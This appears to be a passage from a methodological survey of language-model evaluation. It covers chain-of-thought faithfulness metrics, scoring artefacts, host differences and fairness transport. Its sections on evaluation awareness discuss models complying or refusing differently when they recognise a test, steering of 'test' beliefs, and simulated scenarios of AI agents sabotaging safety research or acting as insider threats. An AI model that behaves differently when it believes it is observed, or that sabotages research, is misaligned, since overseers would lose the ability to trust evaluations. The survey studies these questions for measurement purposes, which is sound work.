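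$$\text{adjusted measure} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}.$$

Three imaginary models show how the adjustment works on four-option questions:

| Model | Answers unchanged by reasoning (%) | Letters unchanged by shuffling (%) | Adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25 | 25 | 1 |
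| Knows every answer | 100 | 25 | 4 |

The original measure gives the first and third models the same score, while the adjusted measure separates them and groups the first with the guesser.

Bentham and colleagues could not test the Anthropic models, so they used three open families. In Pythia DPO, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the unadjusted results had the same V shape as Lanham and colleagues', but with the most changed answers at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The adjustment made the V much shallower, because much of the smallest models' high score came from a tendency to choose particular letters. In Llama 2, the larger models' reasoning looked less faithful before and after the adjustment. The third family, FLAN-T5, showed no clear trend on its own.

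Accuracy also accounted for 74% of the adjusted measure's variation across models and benchmarks, compared with 2.5% for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness. But part of the relation comes from the adjustment itself. When the options are reordered, an accurate model's letter has to follow the correct option, so the denominator falls towards 25% and the adjusted measure rises. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence against the original measure than it appears.

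The original measure has a related problem among strong models, even without the adjustment. A model that can already answer a question will probably give the same answer after writing out its reasoning, however accurately that reasoning describes how it reached the answer. The trend from 13 to 175 billion parameters may only mean that the questions became easy for the larger models. Lanham and colleagues' addition problems are consistent with this, since models of the same size changed their answers less on the easier sums.

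Human labels of faithfulness may rank models in the opposite order to the share of unchanged answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with labels from people who had read the reasoning. Of the reasoning that people labelled unfaithful, 69% accompanied a wrong answer. Answer correctness alone identified unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any specialised metric tested, although an AI judge did better. If that pattern holds across models, a more accurate model would look more faithful by the human labels and less faithful by the share of unchanged answers.

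### Scoring rules that create sensitivity

Part of a model's apparent sensitivity can come from the scoring program. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) traced much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring. Some scoring programs accept only an exact form of words, and others compare the probabilities of fixed answer strings without letting the model write a reply. If a reworded question leads a model to answer "the Netherlands" instead of "Holland", a program that accepts only "Holland" will mark it wrong, even though the two answers mean the same thing. Scores varied less between prompts when a language model judged whether the meaning was right.

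In Kostić and colleagues' study, the measured effect of the synonym edit on SQuAD varied widely with the scoring rule. Across the 23 models, scores for the same replies fell by an average of 4.2 points under exact match, 3.4 under word overlap and 1.8 under similarity of meaning. The similarity score gives partial credit even for poor answers, which compresses its scale, so the 1.8 points can't simply be read as the "true" part of the 4.2. Still, a comparison between models could easily change with the scoring rule if some models are more likely to answer in full sentences.

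The problem gets worse when models are scored differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of small edit, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. A single edit changed the ranking of its six open-weight models in 63% of cases. It scored these models by the probabilities of the answer options, but asked the two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, to write the letter of their answer.

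Padding prompts with stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6.4 points and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's by 3.9, but did not lower the scores of Claude or GPT-5. The commercial models may be more robust to stray characters, but the difference could also come from the scoring method. The open models were scored by next-token probability, and the commercial models by the letters they wrote. Characters at the end of a prompt come just before the answer, so they could disturb the next token's probability more than they disturb a written reply. Scoring the open models by their written letters as well would show how much of the difference remains.

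Across all the edits, GPT-5 lost 4.0 points and Claude lost 1.5. Both were scored the same way, so this comparison is cleaner, but it applies only to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the setting the researchers used.

### Developers and hosts

A "provider" can be a developer, such as OpenAI or Alibaba, which trains a model, or a host, which runs a model on its servers and charges for access. Developers of closed models control who hosts them, but anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so users can often buy access to the same weights from several companies. Differences between hosts of the same weights can only come from how they run the model, while differences between developers' models can also come from any part of training.

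Comparisons between developers are seldom controlled. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. Some prompts promised money for correct answers, but this perturbation had no detectable effect. Each company's best model averaged about 82%, and the researchers attribute most of the variation to a model's tier (whether it is a flagship or a cheaper version) rather than its developer.

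One study tried to treat all models alike by marking any reply longer than 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, as wrong. Identical settings can still affect models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored zero on Sudoku and on counting the zeros in a grid. They may have been unable to do these tasks, or they may have run out of tokens while reasoning. A second run with a higher limit would distinguish between these explanations.

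Hosts can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name. Many reduce costs by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They may also use a different prompt template or different default decoding settings. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the question of whether a host is serving the stated model as a statistical test. For every prompt $x$ in the test, the hypothesis is

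$$P_{\text{host}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is a possible reply and the reference is a copy of the published weights that the researchers run themselves. They collect several replies per prompt from each and measure how different the two collections are. A large enough difference rejects the hypothesis. When they tested commercial hosts of Llama models in 2024, 11 of 31 services had outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

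*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. At one service, the replies sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A separate method for identifying models from their replies gave similar results. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test compares outputs only on the sampled prompts.

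Comparing two hosts' outputs on the original items doesn't settle whether a perturbation effect carries over from one host to the other. One host might score 82% on the originals and 76% on the variants, while another scores 78% and 72%. Their outputs differ, but both scores drop by 6 points. Two hosts could also agree on the originals and differ on the variants, for example if one host's safety filter blocks a word that appears only in the edited text. To compare perturbation effects, researchers should test each host on both versions and estimate the difference between the drops. In Young and Matthews' triage experiment, Gemini 3 Flash changed its ratings more often on one hosting service than on another, though the edits were not exactly the same.

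### Designs that isolate size or hosting

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would train several models that differ only in their number of parameters, with the same text, method and random choices wherever possible. Any difference in the edit's effect across these models would then be caused by size, under that training recipe. Pythia comes close, because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. It was the best-controlled family in Bentham and colleagues' study, but its models were too weak to beat guessing on all of the benchmarks, which made it one of the least informative.

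Even within a controlled model family, researchers must choose which effect of size to estimate. They can keep the training text fixed to isolate the effect of parameter count, or increase it with model size, which is closer to how companies build models. These effects could differ. Researchers should also train several models of each size from different random starting points, because with only one run per size, a peculiarity of one model can look like an effect of size.

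A larger model will usually start with higher accuracy, which may change how much an edit can lower its accuracy. The total effect of size includes this indirect effect. Estimating the direct effect would require comparing sizes at equal ability, and a statistical adjustment may not achieve this. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that general ability scores extracted from many benchmarks are often little more than a proxy for model size. Adjusting for such a score would remove much of the effect under study. Size may also affect how readily a model recognises a test, which matters for experiments that present a task as a test or as real use.

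The effect of hosting is easier to isolate. A researcher can send the originals and variants in random order to several hosts of the same open weights, and to a local copy with known settings, during the same period. Differences in the score drop would then come from hosting. If a host's drop differs from the local copy's, the researcher can change the local copy's precision, prompt template or decoding settings one at a time to see which change reproduces the difference.

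No similar experiment is available for comparing developers, because their data, methods and design choices all differ at once. A buyer choosing between Claude and GPT-5 doesn't need to separate these factors and can compare how the two products respond to the same edits under the settings the buyer would use.

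## Presenting the same task as a test or as real use

Researchers use benchmark results to predict how a model will behave in real use. The prediction can be wrong if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. For example, if a model refuses dangerous requests more often when they look like part of a safety benchmark, its score will overstate how often it refuses them in real use.

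A model's ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. It does no harm by itself, because a model may recognise a test and still treat it like any other prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Sheshadri and colleagues that only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not.

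Giving a model the same task twice, once presented as a test and once as real, measures the effect of the added words. That effect may not match the effect of the model believing that the task is a test, or how the model's behavior differs between tests and real use.

### The phrase, the belief and the gap

Let $w$ be 1 if a prompt contains a phrase such as "this is a test" and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be 1 if the model's internal state represents the prompt as a test and 0 otherwise. ("Belief" is shorthand for this state and implies nothing about consciousness.) $Y_i(w,b)$ is the outcome on task $i$, for instance 1 for a refusal, and $B_i(w)$ is the belief that the model forms when it reads version $w$. Then

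$$\text{phrase effect} = \text{average of } Y_i(1,B_i(1)) - Y_i(0,B_i(0)),$$

$$\text{belief effect} = \text{average of } Y_i(0,1) - Y_i(0,0),$$

$$\text{test–use gap} = \text{average outcome in tests} - \text{average outcome in real use}.$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests when it believes they are a test and 70% when it does not, regardless of how they are worded. The belief effect is the difference, 20 points. In a benchmark, the model recognises 95% of the requests as a test, so it refuses 89% of them. When real users send the same requests, it mistakes 5% for a test and refuses 71%, so the gap between the benchmark and real use is 18 points. Adding "this is a test" to the benchmark raises recognition from 95% to 100% and refusals from 89% to 90%. The phrase effect is 1 point, so a researcher who ran only this experiment would conclude that being tested hardly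 changes how often the model refuses.

The gap can also be large when the belief effect is zero. Most everyday requests are harmless, so any cautious model will refuse far more often on a benchmark of harmful requests.

### Real, hypothetical and graded requests

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured phrase effects in two experiments. In one, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or as hypothetical:

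| Response | Real (%) | Hypothetical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| Soft refusal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Compliance | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Ambiguous | 72.1 | 77.6 |

The model refused about 150 fewer prompts when they were hypothetical, but it complied with hardly any more. Ambiguous replies made up most of the difference. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated behaviour mainly with a simple scoring rule, so it is hard to tell whether those replies contained any harmful help.

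A hypothetical question also differs from a test. People ask hypothetical questions in ordinary use, and a dangerous request may deserve a different answer if nobody intends to act on it. In the model's reasoning texts, 1.7% showed signs of test recognition for the real version and 3.9% for the hypothetical one. Even if these texts all came from different pairs, they would cover only 5.6% of the pairs, so stated recognition cannot explain the whole 5.8-point fall in refusals and probably explains very little of it.

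The wider experiment used harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse them. Thirty-five models responded to the original requests and four reframed versions. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the response.

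These two framings give nearly opposite information about whether the request is a test, but both made the models more cautious by similar amounts. The 1-point difference between them comes closer to measuring the effect of interest than either drop does. Perhaps any statement that the reply matters prompts caution. The "real" framing lowered compliance slightly more than the "graded" one, so these averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety.

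The other two framings moved the average by only 0.1 points, though effects on individual models can be much larger. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points. When a language model scored the replies, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change after correction for multiple testing, compared with only one when a keyword rule scored them.

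To check for noise, the researchers also ran 120 harmless prompts twice with identical text. Compliance changed on at most one prompt per model. But models seldom refuse harmless prompts, so compliance had little room to change. Repeating the unedited harmful requests would have been a better check, and adding a neutral sentence to them would have provided a baseline perturbation.

### Recognising the format

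A model may appear to recognise tests when it has only learnt what benchmark questions usually look like. Nayan and colleagues first asked 37 models to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, while people in an earlier study scored 0.819.

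The next experiment used 5,733 prompts that crossed format with purpose, so some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had apparently been classifying prompts by format. The best of the 32 models in this experiment scored 0.622, but it was a 1-billion-parameter model, and the highest of 32 scores is probably partly due to luck.

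Neutral paraphrasing significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models on a separate set of questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight. Researchers therefore need to compare changes in classification after an edit with changes after a neutral paraphrase, as they do for changes in diagnosis after a gender swap.

Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had another language model sort the explanations. Format and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but about 60% for models near 12 billion. The larger models more often inferred the purpose of a prompt or recalled a known benchmark.

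A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as the hint experiments showed, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This fits the trend, but six models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. The study also reports an average "behavioral flip rate" of about 71% after the researchers edited the prompts and altered the models' activations. This rate measures how often a model changed its label from test to real use, so it is not evidence of how the model would carry out a task.

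In Nayan and colleagues' study, models that classified the chat transcripts better tended to change their answers to harmful requests less when the framing changed (the correlation was −0.79, and adjusting for model size barely changed it). General ability or safety training could produce this pattern. Of the 15 correlations they calculated between six measures of evaluation awareness, this was the only significant one, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its scores on the others.

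### What a model represents and what it states

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signals and statements of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They calculated a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. Scoring new prompts along this direction separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

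However, the models rarely mentioned tests. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 replies per model to questions from an honesty benchmark on a scale from 0 (no sign of recognizing a test) to 3. Between 0.2% and 6.1% of replies scored above zero. These rates depend heavily on the rating scale. On a scale of 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of replies from the post-trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero, compared with about 3% to 6% on the original scale.

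The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which replies would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Part of the reason is arithmetical. If a share $p$ of replies mention a test, even a signal that ranks all of them above the rest has a rank correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.38 when $p$ is 5%. But the correlations were weak even by this standard. In four of the six models, random directions in the activations did better than the calculated one.

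Heidari and colleagues then shifted the activations along the calculated direction, a technique called steering. This raised the average rating on the three-point scale by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and by about 0.2 points in the larger Olmo model. So the direction can affect a model's statements about tests. The experiment did not measure whether the model also did the task differently, which the belief effect requires.

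Steering a model to change its belief that it is being tested may also change other things, so a change in behaviour afterwards does not show that the belief was the cause. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a clear case of this in QwQ-32B. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences, and fixed each neuron at its average for the other sentences. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and refusals of harmful requests fell too. The fall in refusals does not establish that the model had refused because it believed it was in a test.

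However, the disappearance of the written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. The selected neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, although mentions of tests remained rare. The other half could reflect unstated recognition, or some further function of the same neurons. (Activation patching, described earlier, has a similar problem when the patched component does several jobs.)

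Even the direction of the belief effect seems to vary. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "test", it complied with harmful requests more often, by about 7.5 points, and steering towards "real use" made it safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effects of steering also differed in size and direction between models.

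### Sorting runs by stated belief

A simpler approach is to run one scenario many times, sort the runs by whether the model stated that it was in a test, and compare its behaviour in the two groups. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which tested whether AI agents could become insider threats to a company, included such a comparison. The comparison is not randomised, because the model's reasoning determined which group each run joined and also led to the action.

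Suppose the model happens to reason carefully in 100 of 200 runs and hastily in the other 100. It mentions a test in 60 of the careful runs and 10 of the hasty ones. It takes a harmful action in 10% of the careful runs and 50% of the hasty ones, and within each group the rate is the same whether or not it mentions a test. When all 200 runs are sorted by whether the model mentions a test, the harmful action occurs in 11 of the 70 runs with a mention (16%) and 49 of the 130 without one (38%). The 22-point difference comes entirely from how carefully the model reasoned.

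A mention of testing may also not be the cause of a refusal, because the model may decide to refuse first and then mention a possible test to justify the decision. The remaining runs, in which the model doesn't mention a test, don't show how it behaves when it is unaware, since it may recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point when comparing how often the Beam model mentions tests in its developers' evaluations and in real traffic.

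Sorted runs are still useful for finding hypotheses. To test one, a researcher could stop every run at the same point, add a sentence to a random half of them identifying the situation as a test, and let the model continue. Careful and hasty runs would be equally likely to receive the sentence, so comparing the two halves would give the sentence's effect. That effect may differ from the effect of a belief the model reached by itself.

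### Comparing tests with real conversations

Only data from actual use can show the gap between tests and real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had such data at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts of its own work, and it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each type of traditional evaluation and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. These figures show how well the model recognises tests when asked directly. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests.

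The researchers also built a more realistic test by cutting off real conversations after a user's message and having a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely here as in real traffic.

This method isolates the effect of the environment when the same model writes both sets of replies. If GPT-5.4 writes new replies to its own past conversations, the model and the requests are unchanged, so differences in its average behaviour must come from the surrounding software or from chance. Such differences in environment caused most of the largest errors when Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with the previous model. For example, they forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies it would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the actual figure was 35.2. They suspect that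 the main cause was a technical difference between their sampling system and the live product, so a large gap can arise even when a test doesn't look like one.

### Separating the task from its environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, used its own staff's work to separate two sources of test recognition. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as research assistants at an AI company. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulations where another model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls.

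A model might recognise such a scenario from the task itself or from flaws in the simulation. Souly and colleagues therefore collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in the simulated environment. That filled three of four possible combinations:

| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary programming tasks** | Staff use of Claude Code | The same tasks, summarised and rerun |
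| **Chances to sabotage safety research** | No data | The test scenarios |

The top row keeps the tasks roughly constant and changes the environment. When shown one transcript of each kind, the Claude models mostly did worse than chance at choosing the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing. The right-hand column keeps the environment constant and changes the task. This difference was much clearer. All the Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use by their tasks, and their explanations often cited the high stakes.

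In the top row, all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself. For every model except Sonnet 4.5, the comparison therefore changes both the environment and the model that produced the transcripts. The comparison also measures only whether a model can tell the transcripts apart, and a model that can't might still behave differently in the two environments.

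Human reviewers found no sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%, but mentioning it did not mean that the model then treated the scenario as a test. The simulation also complicates these rates because the model playing the user could return to an earlier point and try again, which it often did after a refusal or a mention of testing. The final version of a conversation is therefore partly selected for having neither. Souly and colleagues reported results for the final version, any version and the average across versions, so readers can see the effect of this selection.

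The empty cell in the table is harder to deal with, because companies probably don't yet give models many of these high-stakes tasks. That leaves no real cases to compare with the simulated ones, and more test runs can't supply them. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations has the same limit, since it can't cover uses that a new model's abilities make possible. A sample of 1 million conversations is also likely to miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

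One could fill the missing cell by assuming that the environment has the same effect on sabotage as on ordinary programming (no interaction between task and environment), but this assumption may not hold. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model could behave identically in both cells of the top row and still behave differently in the missing one.

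They also offer a reason to worry less when the task itself leads a model to recognize a test. If a company gave a model such work for real, the high stakes might make it suspect a test there too, and the simulated scenario would then be a fair guide to how it would behave. This depends on the suspicion lasting. A model that handled sensitive research every day, or whose training data described other models doing so, might come to regard it as ordinary work.

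## From benchmark effects to effects on people who use the system

Even a perfectly realistic test ends with the model's reply, while the people affected by a system care about what happens afterwards. The full chain is longer:

$$\text{prompt} \longrightarrow \text{output} \longrightarrow \text{human decision} \longrightarrow \text{outcome}$$

A benchmark perturbation measures only how changing the prompt changes the model's output, and only on the benchmark's items. In an emergency department, for example, a different name in the notes may change the model's urgency rating, but the nurse may not follow the rating, and a longer wait may not harm the patient.

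### Reweighting for a different mix of requests

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows when researchers can use an effect measured in one population to estimate the effect in another, which it calls transport. In one example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, researchers can estimate its average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles effects by the share of New Yorkers at each age.

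For a benchmark, kinds of item take the place of age groups. Let $\Delta_k$ be the accuracy drop on items of kind $k$, and let $q_k$ be that kind's share of real requests. The predicted drop in use is

$$\Delta_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k\,\Delta_k .$$

Suppose an edit lowers the score by 2 points on short items and 12 on long ones. If 70% of a benchmark's items are short, its overall score drops by $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5$ points. If only 20% of real requests are short, the formula predicts a drop of $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 12 = 10$ points, twice the published figure.

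The prediction is also less precise than the benchmark result, because long items make up 30% of the benchmark but get 80% of the weight in the prediction. For 100 items whose scores vary as much as in the 100-item example at the start, the standard error rises from 4.2 to 6.2 points.

The formula assumes that the edit has the same effect on long requests in use as on long items in the benchmark. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The weights adjust for differences in the kind of request, so an arrow into that variable is harmless, but an arrow into the model's reply is a serious problem. The diagram needs an arrow into the reply if the product has a safety filter or system prompt that the benchmark run lacked, or if the model responds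 differently when a request looks like a test.

### Proxies and missing kinds

Reweighting can also make a prediction worse. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill is correlated with age but does not affect how the treatment works. If New Yorkers are no older than Angelenos but acquire the skill sooner, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers need an adjustment. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ.

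Length could be this kind of proxy. Perhaps the edit lowers scores by 12 points on problems with many steps and by 2 on simple ones, and the long benchmark items happen to be the ones with many steps. In use, people write long messages partly because they paste in emails. If 80% of requests are long but only a quarter of those have many steps, and the short ones are all simple, then 20% of requests have many steps. The true drop is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 4$ points. Reweighting by length still predicts a drop of 10, so the unadjusted estimate of 5 is much closer.

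If the benchmark has no items of some kind, there is no $\Delta_k$ to reweight. Suppose 10% of requests include a photograph and the benchmark has none. If the score drops by 10 points on the other 90%, those requests lower the overall score by 9 points. The requests with photographs could change it by anything from −10 to +10 points, so the overall effect is between a gain of 1 point and a loss of 19. Narrowing that range requires data on the requests with photographs or an assumption about them.

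### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In hiring, leaving out one kind of input made a large difference. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates. They varied signals of race and gender in short scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination test and in real résumés from information technology. They averaged the results over four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in four open-weight models.

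Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

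Reweighting the simple prompts could not have predicted this, because none of them contained a company description. Testing one detail at a time would not have been enough either. When the three commercial models reasoned in writing before deciding, Meta's description produced no measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that condition, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

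An instruction to be selective also changes how many candidates a model accepts, and this alone can change the gap in interview rates. For example, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds produces a gap of 12 points if the model accepts half of the white candidates, but less than 1 point if it accepts 98% of them. The realistic details may therefore partly have exposed a tendency that was already present. The gap affects applicants either way, but it would be easier to predict at another company if the shift in log-odds stayed constant than if each new detail changed it. Adding a neutral passage of the same length as a baseline perturbation would help show whether the company details mattered or only the added text.

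In another experiment, the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college also conveys prestige and location, so this edit is a compound treatment. Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction in the models' activations from a separate set of prompts. Moving every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction greatly reduced the college gap. This is the best evidence that race mattered, although the direction may also carry information other than race.

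All these results show how the prompt affects the model's output. The scenarios typically had no detailed job descriptions, and no recruiter read the recommendations. Effects on people also depend on the system around the model. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model Command A, cites work by Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant and concludes that the retrieval stage has the largest influence on demographic fairness in a hiring pipeline. An experiment that gives the model every résumé does not test that stage.

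Recruiters may also have their own biases. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) cites a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap in the opposite direction from the models'. If recruiters today had a similar bias, the final interview rates could favour either group, depending on how closely recruiters followed the model.

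### A user's name in real conversations

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied fairness towards the people using a chatbot, rather than people the model is judging. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later chats. The researchers took real first messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. The final dataset had 1.1 million English messages, sent up to January 2024. Because it was a random sample of real chats, it needed no reweighting to represent those subscribers.

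GPT-4o compared pairs of replies to the same message. It did not know which reply had gone to which name, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs. In one example, a user asks for "ECE" projects, which the model takes to mean either education or engineering. Let $a$ be the chance that a woman gets education projects and $b$ the chance that a man does. The researchers subtract the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the rate of pairs that fit it:

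$$a(1-b) - (1-a)b = a-b .$$

If $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 50%, 30% of pairs fit the stereotype and 20% reverse it, for a net rate of 10%. If both chances are 50%, 25% of pairs still fit the stereotype, but another 25% reverse it, so the net rate is zero. Subtracting the reversed pairs avoids the problem with flip rates in the medical experiments.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for every model tested. It was higher when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Reply quality did not differ significantly between male and female names.

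Even these figures can't be applied directly to all ChatGPT use, because at the time ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. If those chats resembled the rest, and a name had no effect where ChatGPT did not know it, the net rate across all chats would be below 0.015%. Across tasks, rates in GPT-4o mini were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory feature as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

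Eloundou and colleagues checked the AI judge against crowd workers, using public conversations to protect users' privacy. The judge's ratings correlated with the workers' average ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, so the gender results are the most trustworthy. The workers were judging other people's conversations, so their ratings don't measure what users did with the replies. Like the hiring experiment, the study tests the link from prompt to output, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the real-world effects. Changing only the name also misses differences in how groups of people write and what they ask about.

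The experiment stops at the first reply because a different reply may change what the user writes next, and the rest of the stored conversation would then no longer apply. Suppose an edit lowers the accuracy of first replies from 80% to 70%, and half of the users who get a wrong answer notice, ask again and get the right one. Final accuracy is then 90% without the edit and 85% with it, a drop of 5 points instead of 10. But if the edit also makes wrong answers sound more certain, perhaps only a fifth of the users who get one notice. Final accuracy with the edit is then 76%, a drop of 14 points.

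The share of users who ask again depends on the reply, so it is not a fixed feature of the population like age. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple reweighting formula is wrong for variables that respond to the treatment. The weights must reflect how people behave under each version. Researchers can't get these weights from a benchmark of single questions, but they can get them by running both versions with real users, or sometimes from records of ordinary use under stronger assumptions.

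### Members of the public asking for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of what people decide after talking to a model, reported in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 participants descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked them to identify what might be wrong and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or managing at home. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

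| | Relevant condition identified (%) | Right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Participants using the models | below 34.5 | below 44.2 |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. A hospital relying on the models' own scores would have expected a large benefit.

Because participants were randomly assigned, comparing them with the control group gives a sound estimate of how access to these models affected people's decisions. The gap between the two rows of the table has a less specific meaning, because a model tested alone received the whole description, while a participant had to choose what to type, understand the replies and settle on an answer. Some participants left important details out of their messages, and others gave final answers that omitted a condition the model had mentioned.

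Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. These conversations did not predict the failures that occurred with people. A simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than a worried person would, and may be better at finding the important part of a long reply.

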